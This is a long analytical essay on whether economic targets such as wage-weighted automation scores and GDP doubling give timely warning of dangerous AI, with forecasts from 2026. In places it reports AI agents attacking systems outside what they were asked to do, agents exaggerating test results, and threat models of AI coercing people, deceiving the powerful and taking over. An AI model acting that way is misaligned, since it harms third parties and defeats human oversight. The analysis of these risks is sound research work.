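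The Hugging Face break-in doesn't fit a model in which harm starts with a person who wants to cause it. According to OpenAI, AI agents taking a cyber test compromised another organization's systems, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI later built simulations with similar temptations, and GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of them, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more unauthorized attacks by Astra than by Sol in a different set of simulations. Because the results depend so much on the test, it would be unwise to assume that the chance of an unprompted attack is zero. If it isn't zero, the risk of harm depends on the number of AI agents at work as well as the number of criminals.

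### What defenders gain

Finding a flaw is also the first step in fixing it. OpenAI is reporting the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found during testing to the software's maintainers. A fix is as easy to copy as an attack. A software company can also use AI to look for flaws before it releases a product, while attackers have no access to it.

In the invented example, AI gave attackers 100 times as many attempts and raised expected harm from $1 billion to $100 billion. If defenders used AI to cut the success rate of attacks from 5% to 0.05%, expected harm would return to $1 billion. A tenfold cut, to 0.5%, would leave expected harm at $10 billion, still ten times the original level.

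Defenders may have an early lead. In August 2026, a group of AI and security companies published an open letter urging organizations to use the "defenders' window" to fix weaknesses that have built up over years. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the signatories expected AI attacks to become more numerous and complicated within months. The signatories sell the tools they recommended, but their reasoning is sound. If the best models reach trusted defenders first, the defenders can repair flaws before attackers have equally good models. Downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so the window may be short.

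The advantage also depends on people installing the repairs. A large bank can do this in days, while a small hospital may run the same unrepaired equipment for years. After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). Safeguards against attackers can also slow defenders, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work at first.

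Copying helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. AI may speed up vaccine design, but people still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and deliver it to millions of patients, while a pathogen spreads without any of that work. A given uplift in biology is therefore probably more dangerous than a similar uplift in cyber offense, although the evidence for the cyber uplift is much stronger.

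### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

Most software flaws affect one product, but a weakness in a widely used encryption method can affect every product that relies on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced that the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither discovery affected any system in use.

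On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government, and they are not disclosing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics.

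Because the companies withheld the details, outsiders can't use the statement to work out how much damage an attacker could do. It is stronger evidence about who might find such weaknesses. Two companies did so independently within months, so a rival company or a foreign government plausibly could too. The companies draw the same conclusion and argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. They have an interest in continuing that research, but their separate discoveries support them on this point.

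Defenders have responded quickly by the standards of the field. On December 2, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, signed on to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which backs a US government call to adopt the new standards as soon as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now but are aiming for the first half of 2027 instead. Even two of the best-equipped companies in the world need months to replace cryptography that AI helped to undermine, and many smaller organizations will probably take longer.

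## The case for watching the whole economy

Even if AI research, biology and cyber offense have great strategic weight, an economic measure could still give enough warning if AI takes over a large share of ordinary jobs before it masters research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 article for Epoch AI that events would happen in that order. They were responding to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had each put faster research at or near the top of AI's likely benefits.

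### How much growth comes from research

Erdil and Barnett start with what made US labor productivity grow by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The table breaks down that growth using their figures.

| Source of growth | Percentage points per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Research paid for by companies | 0.2 | 11% |
| Publicly funded research | 0.2 | 11% |
| Other gains in efficiency, such as better management | 0.4 | 21% |
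| More capital per worker, and other factors | 1.1 | 58% |
| **Total** | **1.9** | **100%** |

Research therefore explains about 20% of the growth. Capital contributed about five times as much to growth as private research did, roughly in line with US spending of about $5 trillion a year on capital investment and $1 trillion on private research.

The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1% more labor raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of 1% more research. At those rates, doubling labor would raise output by about 52%, compared with about 9% for doubling research.

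Official figures might understate research's contribution, because good ideas spread to companies that didn't pay for them. But Erdil and Barnett calculate that even if research explained every gain in efficiency, 1% more research would raise output by only about 0.3%, half the effect of 1% more labor. They accept that automating all research and nothing else would be very valuable, adding at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they think the same technology would be worth more doing all the other work in the economy.

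Cunningham shows how much growth labor alone could produce. If AI systems could do everything a person can, including physical work through robots, and their number doubled every year, GDP would soon roughly double every year too, once investment caught up. Slow adoption would not prevent this. Even if businesses closed only 3.5% of the gap between actual and possible output each year, output would more than double within about five years, because by then possible output would be 32 times its starting level.

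### Why research might be automated late

Medical research includes physical work, though people tend to think of research as pure reasoning, which AI is good at. Erdil and Barnett went through the 14 tasks that the O*NET job database lists for medical scientists and judged that only six, such as writing articles and grant applications, needed abstract reasoning alone. The others included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes. Of the five most important tasks, only one needed reasoning alone.

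OpenAI's GPT-4.5 then sorted the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only reasoning, those that need skilled computer use, and those that need physical presence. Much of the work required more than reasoning. An AI system that could do all of it would have to run long projects, coordinate with colleagues, and recover from mistakes. A system with those abilities could also do most other jobs.

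Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary work first, in waves that displace many workers. They call this takeoff "diffuse and salient", meaning it would spread across the whole economy and be obvious to everyone. Public opinion would shift long before AI transformed science, and governments would have years to respond. They also conclude that ordinary work skills are probably more important to track than performance on research tasks, which is nearly the opposite of the objection to economic definitions.

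Erdil had a commercial interest in broad automation around that time. A 2025 interview with Patel introduced Erdil as a founder of Mechanize, a company "dedicated to automating all work". This is a reason to check the argument carefully, but most of its figures come from government statistics and published research.

The choice of medical scientists matters more. They make up over half of the biology wage bill, so the list is a fair test for that field. But unlike medical scientists, who handle tissue samples, AI researchers do nearly all of their work on a computer. AI could therefore learn to do it without robots, while nurses, cooks and builders kept their jobs.

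### Economic value and timing are separate questions

Research could be a small part of AI's economic value and still matter most for safety. The 20% figure covers all research, from drugs to tractors, in a period when people did nearly all of it, so it can't show what happens when AI starts to do AI research.

The claim that research ability arrives late matters for safety because, if it is wrong, the wage-weighted score could rise too late to serve as a warning. A government could see a low score and healthy employment figures while AI companies handed their research over to AI.

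Economic value might affect timing indirectly, through incentives. Erdil and Barnett expect AI companies to earn more from systems that do office work than from systems that help scientists. But an AI company doesn't need a customer for AI research, since it can use the results in its own next model. AI companies are already spending heavily on this research. Patel (2026) notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that in summer 2026, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used coding agents most increased their daily use from about $1,000 each to over $7,000.

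### What AI learned to do first

In 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. It also settled hundreds of other questions, including some that leading mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. In November, US unemployment was 4.0%. Hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000, according to HRD America's December report, but this was far short of the waves of job losses that Erdil and Barnett expected to come first.

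Mathematics is an unusual kind of research, however, because a computer can check a proof. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies don't need it to, because they care whether a new training method works, and much of the progress has come from combining existing ideas. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas, for example, thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

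That reply is only partly convincing. Unlike a small training experiment, a proof checker gives a certain answer with little effort. The agents that exaggerated their results in Epoch AI's post-training test could not have done so with a checked proof.

How easy work is to check seems to be a better predictor of whether AI will automate it than whether it counts as research. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt expects that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time at some easy-to-check software tasks that need few new ideas but would take a person years or even decades. Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to just under 30%, so the hard-to-check parts could well take longer.

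Most jobs mix both kinds of work, which helps explain why AI can do well on tests of office tasks without replacing office workers. On GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark built from well-paid digital occupations, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, but Epoch AI points out that the economic effects remained small. A benchmark task comes with everything needed to complete it, whereas an employee spends months learning how a particular workplace runs. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) says that models are still held back in white-collar work because they are weak at this kind of learning, but argues that AI could take over AI research anyway.

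Two economic measures therefore gave very different signals. Someone who treated GDPval as a warning would have acted early, but might have dismissed it as a false alarm when few jobs disappeared. Anyone waiting for unemployment to rise would still have been waiting in November. Unemployment responds slowly because employers can stop hiring without firing anyone, and people who lose one job may find another.

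The order also differs between the three fields. Cyber offense needs no laboratory, and AI models were breaking into the UK government's hardest simulated network while most people's jobs had barely changed. In biology, hands-on work still seems to slow novices down, which fits Erdil and Barnett's account better. For AI research, the order depends on how much of the job AI must automate to make a difference.

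### Why partial automation does not settle the matter

AI companies already delegate much of their research to AI. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google's production code, though people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the figures Anthropic now publishes on how much of its research AI performs. Anthropic's Claude models "led" more than 26% of that work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

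These numbers do not show that AI can do without researchers. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra compares research with farming. Tractors and harvesters do an enormous amount of farm work, and yields would probably fall by well over 90% without them. But if every farmer stopped working, the machines would stand idle and output would fall by 100%. Cotra uses this test to define three milestones for any field:

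- **Adequacy:** machines can make at least some progress with no people involved.
- **Parity:** removing the machines would slow the field more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would speed the field up.

Cotra thought AI systems were close to adequacy at AI research but had probably not reached it, because teams of agents left entirely alone would get stuck within weeks. This is hard to test because no company would stop its human researchers' work to do it.

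Another problem with counting code is that people write more of it when it takes less effort. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa models what happens if researchers also need to do work that AI doesn't speed up, such as deciding what to test. If that work originally took half their time and nothing can replace it, even instant coding could at most double useful output, however much more code they wrote. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with some of these assumptions.

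Erdil and Barnett could still be right that full automation of research will come late, but AI can speed research up without replacing every researcher. METR (2026) criticized an Anthropic risk report in May for overlooking the chance of a substantial acceleration before full automation. Six months later, METR found signs of such an acceleration at Anthropic.

METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how they analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies'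 models. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the result as a sign that a dramatic acceleration has already begun. That is a reasonable reading of the central estimate, but the low end of the range implies almost no acceleration, and Google reported no significant acceleration in its own research. A doubling at one company is also well short of the explosive progress that Erdil and Barnett said would follow mass automation, so their prediction has not failed. But if METR's central estimate is right, AI noticeably sped up AI research before it caused large job losses, and an economic warning comes late when events happen in that order.

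How late a system would pass the wage-weighted test depends on the threshold. Management, business, computing, engineering, science and law occupations earn about 36% of US wages. A system that could do all of that work, including AI research, but nothing else would score only 0.36 and fail any test that requires "most" work. Adding teaching, sales and office work might push it over half, but probably not to the 90% that forecasters often use. A system would reach a 20% threshold much sooner, but might still be a poor researcher at that point.

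Erdil remains skeptical about the software feedback loop, in part because experiments need computing power. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gives a 10–20% chance that the loop produces many orders of magnitude of improvement within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, thinks this is more likely than not. Even Erdil's estimate is too high for a government to rely on unemployment as its only warning.

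### An AI population that needs no people

Some risks depend on how broad AI's abilities are, and a list of three dangerous fields could miss them. In a January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a milestone called self-sufficient AI, a population of AI systems and supporting machines that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died.

Better software would let more copies of the AI systems run on the same chips for a while, but eventually they would need more hardware. They would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build data centers to hold them. They would also have to run power plants and repair whatever broke. This work would take robots as well as intelligence, and the robots would need maintenance too.

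Cotra chose self-sufficiency as the milestone because of its link to human extinction. An AI system that wanted to survive could not kill everyone while it relied on people to keep the power on. Reaching self-sufficiency would remove that obstacle. But AI systems might take control of the world without being self-sufficient, by coercing or persuading people to do the physical work, so Cotra warns against waiting for the milestone before taking precautions.

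The milestone depends on how widely people use AI as well as on what it can do. A system might be clever enough to run a power plant but still lose electricity if the people running all the plants suddenly disappeared. Cotra considers this dependence useful, because companies that make chips and AI will race to automate their own work as soon as they can. On this view, establishing self-sufficiency would require looking at mines, factories and power stations, because a capability test of one model could never show it.

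Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance within twenty years below 10%, and his median estimate is fifty years. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Lee cites Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier and still haven't. A humanoid robot that breaks down every week may impress people in a demonstration but cannot replace a worker. Lee also suspects that restarting the world's chip factories without their current staff could take decades, even with all the machines and textbooks intact, because so much of the knowledge is in people's heads.

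Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge because it is profitable, and that smarter systems will learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. Lee has the better evidence about how slowly robots have spread so far. Cotra may be right about the future if the main problem is the robots' software rather than their hardware, but the two disagree about that too.

An economic measure would capture much of the relevant progress, since people are paid wages for mining, construction, trucking and electrical repair. But it could make self-sufficiency look closer than it is. Suppose keeping AI running takes 1,000 kinds of work, and AI can do 990 of them. Its average score would be 99%, but it would still need people for the other ten. Lee expects something similar within each job, with specialized robots doing 95–99% of the work and a person carrying parts or fixing breakdowns.

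Cotra would therefore like someone to map the whole chain and track how many people it needs. Cotra guesses that it needs tens of millions today. The number matters because AI systems would struggle to coerce that many people, but if the chain needed only a few hundred, a small group of willing helpers might be enough.

Cotra also expects AI research to reach all three milestones before the physical production of AI does. More capable systems would then learn to operate robots from much less data. Erdil and Barnett expect the reverse order. If Cotra is right, broad automation would be a useful sign that a late and dangerous stage was approaching, but a poor sign that AI research had begun to accelerate.

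### Losing influence as AI replaces labor

A more gradual danger requires neither self-sufficient AI nor AI that wants power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaced people in these roles, voting and consumer choice would still exist, but companies and governments would have less incentive to keep people content.

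Wages are central to this argument. About 60% of US GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People can influence what the economy produces by spending money, and most of them get that money by working. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already the case in some oil-rich states.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford basic needs. The relative kind would be easy to miss. If the economy grew tenfold while labor's share fell from 60% to 10%, total wages would still rise by 67%, and most people might feel better off. In the absolute kind, AI companies could outbid people for land and energy, making necessities unaffordable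 even in a very rich economy.

Competition would drive either outcome. A company that insisted on human managers would lose to one that let AI make decisions faster, and students would have less reason to train for jobs that AI was about to take. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this risk as unintentional and as involving many AI systems, with no single system responsible. Testing a model before release would do little to manage it. The paper concludes that much of that work has to happen after deployment, by protecting people's livelihoods and controlling how AI enters society.

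An obvious reply is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as if it developed by its own logic and society merely adjusted. The feedback loops they describe all make the danger worse. Jedlička expects conflict instead, as people form movements, demand new laws and refuse to use certain products, perhaps well before the technology arrives. Expectations alone could cause a sharp break in society, just as a rumor can cause a run on a healthy bank.

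Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence politics and culture, making resistance harder over time. Whether people resist in time probably depends on how early they see the problem, so Erdil and Barnett's prediction is encouraging. Sudden, visible job losses would give people a reason to organize while employers and governments still needed them, whereas a slow decline hidden by rising incomes would not.

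Jedlička's criticism is a reason to think disempowerment less likely, though it is hard to say how much less, since no past technology could replace most human work. But it doesn't make a list of dangerous fields any better at detecting disempowerment. A company could pass every test for pathogens, hacking and AI research and still sell AI systems that do the work of accountants, managers and officials, making human labor unnecessary. The wage-weighted score would rise as those systems improved, and labor's share of national income would show whether people were losing economic power.

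## What economic targets do to forecasts

The objection's fourth premise is that economic definitions influence forecasts, or the thresholds at which developers and governments act. Forecasters have used economic targets for years. The best-known target concerns world output rather than the share of work an AI system can do, but it raises the same problem.

### Christiano's doubling test

People who argued about whether takeoff would be fast or slow often meant different things by the words. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth, output doubles about every 23 years. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be extraordinary.

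Christiano expected takeoff to be slow, because a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the best one. He therefore expected someone to build a slightly worse AGI first, and thought it would already transform the economy. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for times in history when output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found them only before 3000 BC. This gives Christiano's view some support, though estimates of output that far back are very rough.

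The LessWrong discussion *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case where AI is a perfect substitute for people and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles in a single year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much. If human output stays at 1, total output goes from 1.01 to 1.04, 1.11, 1.33, 2 and 4, so annual growth rises from 2% to 100% in four years. Output almost doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling, and a little growth in human output would complete that doubling, so this takeoff counts as slow. Someone who waited for 20% growth before acting would have two years left until growth reached 100%.

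### Two effects of the same cause

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that world output is a poor target for AI forecasts. People who want to reduce the risk from AI need to know how long they have until what Kokotajlo calls the point of no return, after which they have lost most of their ability to do so. It is probably a drawn-out period rather than a single day, and it could pass well before any disaster, for example while a company is still training a dangerous system.

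Faster growth would be an effect of AI progress. Kokotajlo thinks other possible causes, such as fusion power or space mining, are unlikely to speed up the world economy within twenty years. Using output to predict AI is therefore like using global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn. The point of no return would also be an effect of AI progress, but it may need different abilities and follow them after a different delay. We can write this as

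years from the point of no return to faster growth = (T₁ − T₀) + (L₁ − L₀)

T₁ is the date when AI gains the abilities that speed up growth, and L₁ is the delay before growth responds. T₀ and L₀ are the corresponding date and delay for the point of no return. Faster growth and the point of no return coincide only if T₁ − T₀ and L₁ − L₀ are both close to zero or cancel out. Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects that.

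There are reasons to expect L₁ to be longer than L₀. To speed up the whole economy, companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms, and the AI has to cost less than the workers it replaces. A single system that secretly guided a political faction could be worth running even at a million dollars a day. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, and many good products take longer than that to dominate a market. An AI system with harmful goals might only have to persuade powerful people to keep ignoring those who warn about it, without seizing power itself.

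Kokotajlo lists other routes that need little or no economic growth. AI persuasion tools could damage public reasoning so badly that people can't agree on what to do about the risk, and rival superpowers could hoard their best AI instead of selling it. Dozens of governments and other groups can already cause a catastrophe, but none can raise world growth to 9% a year, which Kokotajlo later gave as an example of a noticeable acceleration. This last comparison is the closest to biology and cyber offense.

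Kokotajlo's essay also sketches an argument with two cases. If the strategically important abilities arrive together, AI goes from doing nothing important to doing everything within a short time, and growth speeds up too late to be a useful signal. If they don't arrive together, the abilities that speed up the economy could come before or after the dangerous ones, so growth is an unreliable signal. The first case assumes that the abilities arrive quickly as well as together. If they all improved together over twenty years, output would give plenty of warning.

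The point of no return could come before faster growth, at the same time or years later. Kokotajlo does not claim to have shown that it will come first, and treats this uncertainty as a reason not to use growth as a stand-in for it.

### The colonial precedent

By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the world's oceans. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world economic growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. Kokotajlo argues that people outside Europe had therefore passed their own point of no return long before there was anything unusual in economic output.

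One commenter replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. The UK's population grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14% over the previous five centuries, which was already fast by historical standards. At today's speeds, the same pattern would have US output double in 15 years and then again in 7, with the strangest events during the second doubling. Kokotajlo answered that 1700 was about the first time an observer could have been confident of a change, and by then it was too late. But he accepted that the precedent was weaker support than it had first seemed, and that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output.

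The precedent shows that conquest can come before a boom. It provides little evidence of how often that happens, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on it, partly because it has no obvious counterpart to an AI system that pursues the wrong goals.

### Two takeoffs that the doubling test gets wrong

Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return: people have a chance to learn from smaller failures, many people are worried, AI systems differ from one another, several projects are close to the lead, and the world has become visibly strange. These conditions are harder to measure than output, and two invented scenarios show how the conditions and output can diverge.

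In one scenario, businesses take years to adopt new AI, while a dangerous system can neutralize its opponents quickly. By the time that system exists, profitable weaker AI and a series of smaller failures have already alarmed everyone. The point of no return passes before growth picks up. Growth then jumps from 3% a year to 300% with no period at 30% in between, so takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though people had plenty of warning.

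In the other scenario, a government joins with a leading company and takes over the country's major computing centers. They build a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It is bad at recognizing and handling objects but good at science and at predicting what people will do, and it soon neutralizes its opponents. The system is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, even though people had almost no warning.

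### Objections to Kokotajlo's argument

Output is at least easy to measure, and critics can fairly ask for an alternative. In another version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo replies that a vague definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong one. This answer is reasonable for deciding what to worry about, but less helpful to a government that needs to know when to act.

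Another suggestion was to track the market value of AI companies, which can rise long before output does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be significantly better. Six years later, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used a related measure, AI companies' revenue, as one way to predict when a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They preferred a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up those engineers.

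A third objection is that AI could be useful in many more ways than it could end human control, so some useful abilities should come first. Kokotajlo supposes that AI must automate about 30% of human tasks to speed up growth noticeably, and thinks those tasks could well include enough to cause a point of no return. This shows only that the dangerous abilities could come first.

Christiano's own reply is stronger. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano argued that companies will develop AI products much faster than earlier kinds of product, so these products can speed up the economy before much better systems exist. If he is right, L₁ is short and output is a better guide than history suggests. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful, but neither he nor Christiano changed position.

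Historical evidence supports Kokotajlo's claim about the delay. Matthew Barnett pointed out in a comment that steam engines, electric motors and computers all required costly reorganization, and that such technologies can reduce output and employment at first. Regulation could add to the delay. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* suggests that governments might keep AI from changing housing or medicine but not from doing other important work. It also notes that the replacement of typists by computers didn't show up in GDP. In 2026, AI systems learned to break into well-protected networks while employment barely changed, which fits this pattern. But nobody can yet observe when the point of no return falls, so these events support only the part of Kokotajlo's argument about the delay.

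### Davidson's two sets of weights

The headline figure in Tom Davidson's takeoff model for Open Philanthropy weights tasks by economic value, but the model also tracks how much of software and hardware research AI can automate. Davidson ran many simulations with different assumptions. The table shows how long takeoff, from 20% to 100% automation, lasted by each measure.

| Percentile of simulations | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in software and hardware research |
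|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 20th | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 9.6 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 14.6 years |

Research takes longer in the table because AI reaches the 20% mark earlier in research than in the economy as a whole. In one of Davidson's examples, by the time AI can do 20% of economic tasks, it has already automated 40% of research tasks.

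That difference has a large effect on the pace of research. In Davidson's basic model, automating a fraction x of the tasks multiplies the work done by at least 1/(1 − x), because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. With unlimited AI labor for the automated tasks, the multiplier is up to 1/(1 − x)³, given Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks. A headline figure of 20% is compatible with x being either 20% or 40%, but research speeds up by a factor of 1.25 to 1.95 in the first case and 1.7 to 4.6 in the second.

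AI research can therefore change when an economic target is met, even though it makes up almost none of the target. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about 12 years without AI automation and about 5 with it. Help from pre-AGI systems brings AGI forward by about six years. The model's median date for AGI was 2043, a decade earlier than in the older model it extended.

Davidson notes that the model leaves out the delay between developing an AI system and deploying it, and can't predict when AI will become good at deception. The model therefore doesn't give a date for Kokotajlo's point of no return. But Davidson separately gave about a 15% chance to the outcome that worried Kokotajlo, in which AI becomes able to disempower humanity before its economic effect reaches $3 trillion a year, roughly the value of automating 6% of cognitive work.

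### One capability path, three dates

Forecasters can agree about everything AI will be able to do and still give different dates for AGI. As an example with invented figures, suppose that in 2027 AI can do 20% of all work, weighted by wages, and 60% of AI research. The share of work it can't do shrinks by 3% a year. In 2030 AI becomes able to do all AI research, and after that, better systems cut the remaining share by a third each year. Employers start using each new ability five years after AI gains it. Output is proportional to 1/(1 − x), where x is the share of work that AI actually does.

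| Year | AI research that AI can do | Wage-weighted score | World output (2027 = 100) | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60% | 20% | 100 | 3% |
| 2030 | **100%** | 27% | 110 | 3% |
| 2031 | 100% | 51% | 113 | 3% |
| 2033 | 100% | 78% | 120 | 3% |
| 2035 | 100% | **90%** | 128 | 3% |
| 2036 | 100% | 94% | 191 | 50% |
| 2037 | 100% | 96% | **287** | 50% |

A forecaster would give the date as 2030 if the target is automated AI research, 2035 if it is a wage-weighted score of 90%, and 2037 if it is a doubling of output within four years. Output in 2037 is 2.4 times its 2033 level. Takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, because no one-year doubling has happened yet, but growth was still 3% in the year when AI became able to do 90% of all work. If the point of no return came in 2032, only a forecaster using the research target would have had any warning.

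The later dates also depend on assumptions that are unrelated to research ability and don't change the 2030 date for automated AI research. If employers adopted AI after one year instead of five, output would reach its target in 2033, before the wage-weighted score did. If automating AI research had no effect on the pace of progress, so that the remaining work kept shrinking by 3% a year, the score wouldn't reach 90% until 2096.

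### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May, uses the broadest of the prominent 2026 targets. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. Unlike a wage-weighted score, this definition lets a single small occupation delay AGI. A system that a company used only for its own research wouldn't qualify, because it wouldn't be commercially available.

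The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters' median was 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century would move the experts' median to about 2057, based on a rough interpolation.

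Other forecasters have chosen AI research as their target. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term roughly means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

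In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave dates for both kinds of target, as the table shows. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil did the same two weeks later in a debate Patel hosted.

| Forecaster | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | Beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
| Panel superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
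| Lifland and colleagues | Automates all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Fully automates AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Ege Erdil | Beats any human expert after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
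| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Christiano has also made a forecast that doesn't depend on output. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. If that happened and output then doubled within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first, so it would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's 2018 test.

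### Different targets or different beliefs

The gap between 2027 for an AI researcher and 2050 for AGI seems to come from the difference between a research target and an economic one. We can check how much of the gap this explains by comparing dates that the same people gave for different targets, and then dates that different people gave for similar targets.

The panel's experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, twenty years before their median date for AGI. The choice of target therefore changes their forecast a great deal, though completing long software tasks is easier than replacing AI researchers. For Lifland and colleagues, the gap between a superhuman AI researcher and the automation of all white-collar work may be only months, and Patel's gap is a few years at most.

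Forecasters also give very different dates for similar broad targets. Lifland and colleagues think AI could well automate all white-collar work before 2028, Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and the panel's median for beating top professionals is around 2050. The panel's target differs in having conditions on cost and public availability, but those can hardly account for twenty years, so most of the gap between 2027 and 2050 reflects different beliefs.

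Much of that disagreement seems to be about what happens after AI can do AI research. Erdil traced his main disagreement with Kokotajlo to the strength of the software feedback loop. Forecasters who expect a strong loop will give nearly the same date for every target, because they think automated research will soon lead to everything else. Those who expect a weak loop, or who think, as Erdil and Barnett did, that broad automation comes first, can put the dates decades apart or in the opposite order. The choice of target therefore matters most to people who doubt the loop, who also have the least reason to think AI research needs its own target.

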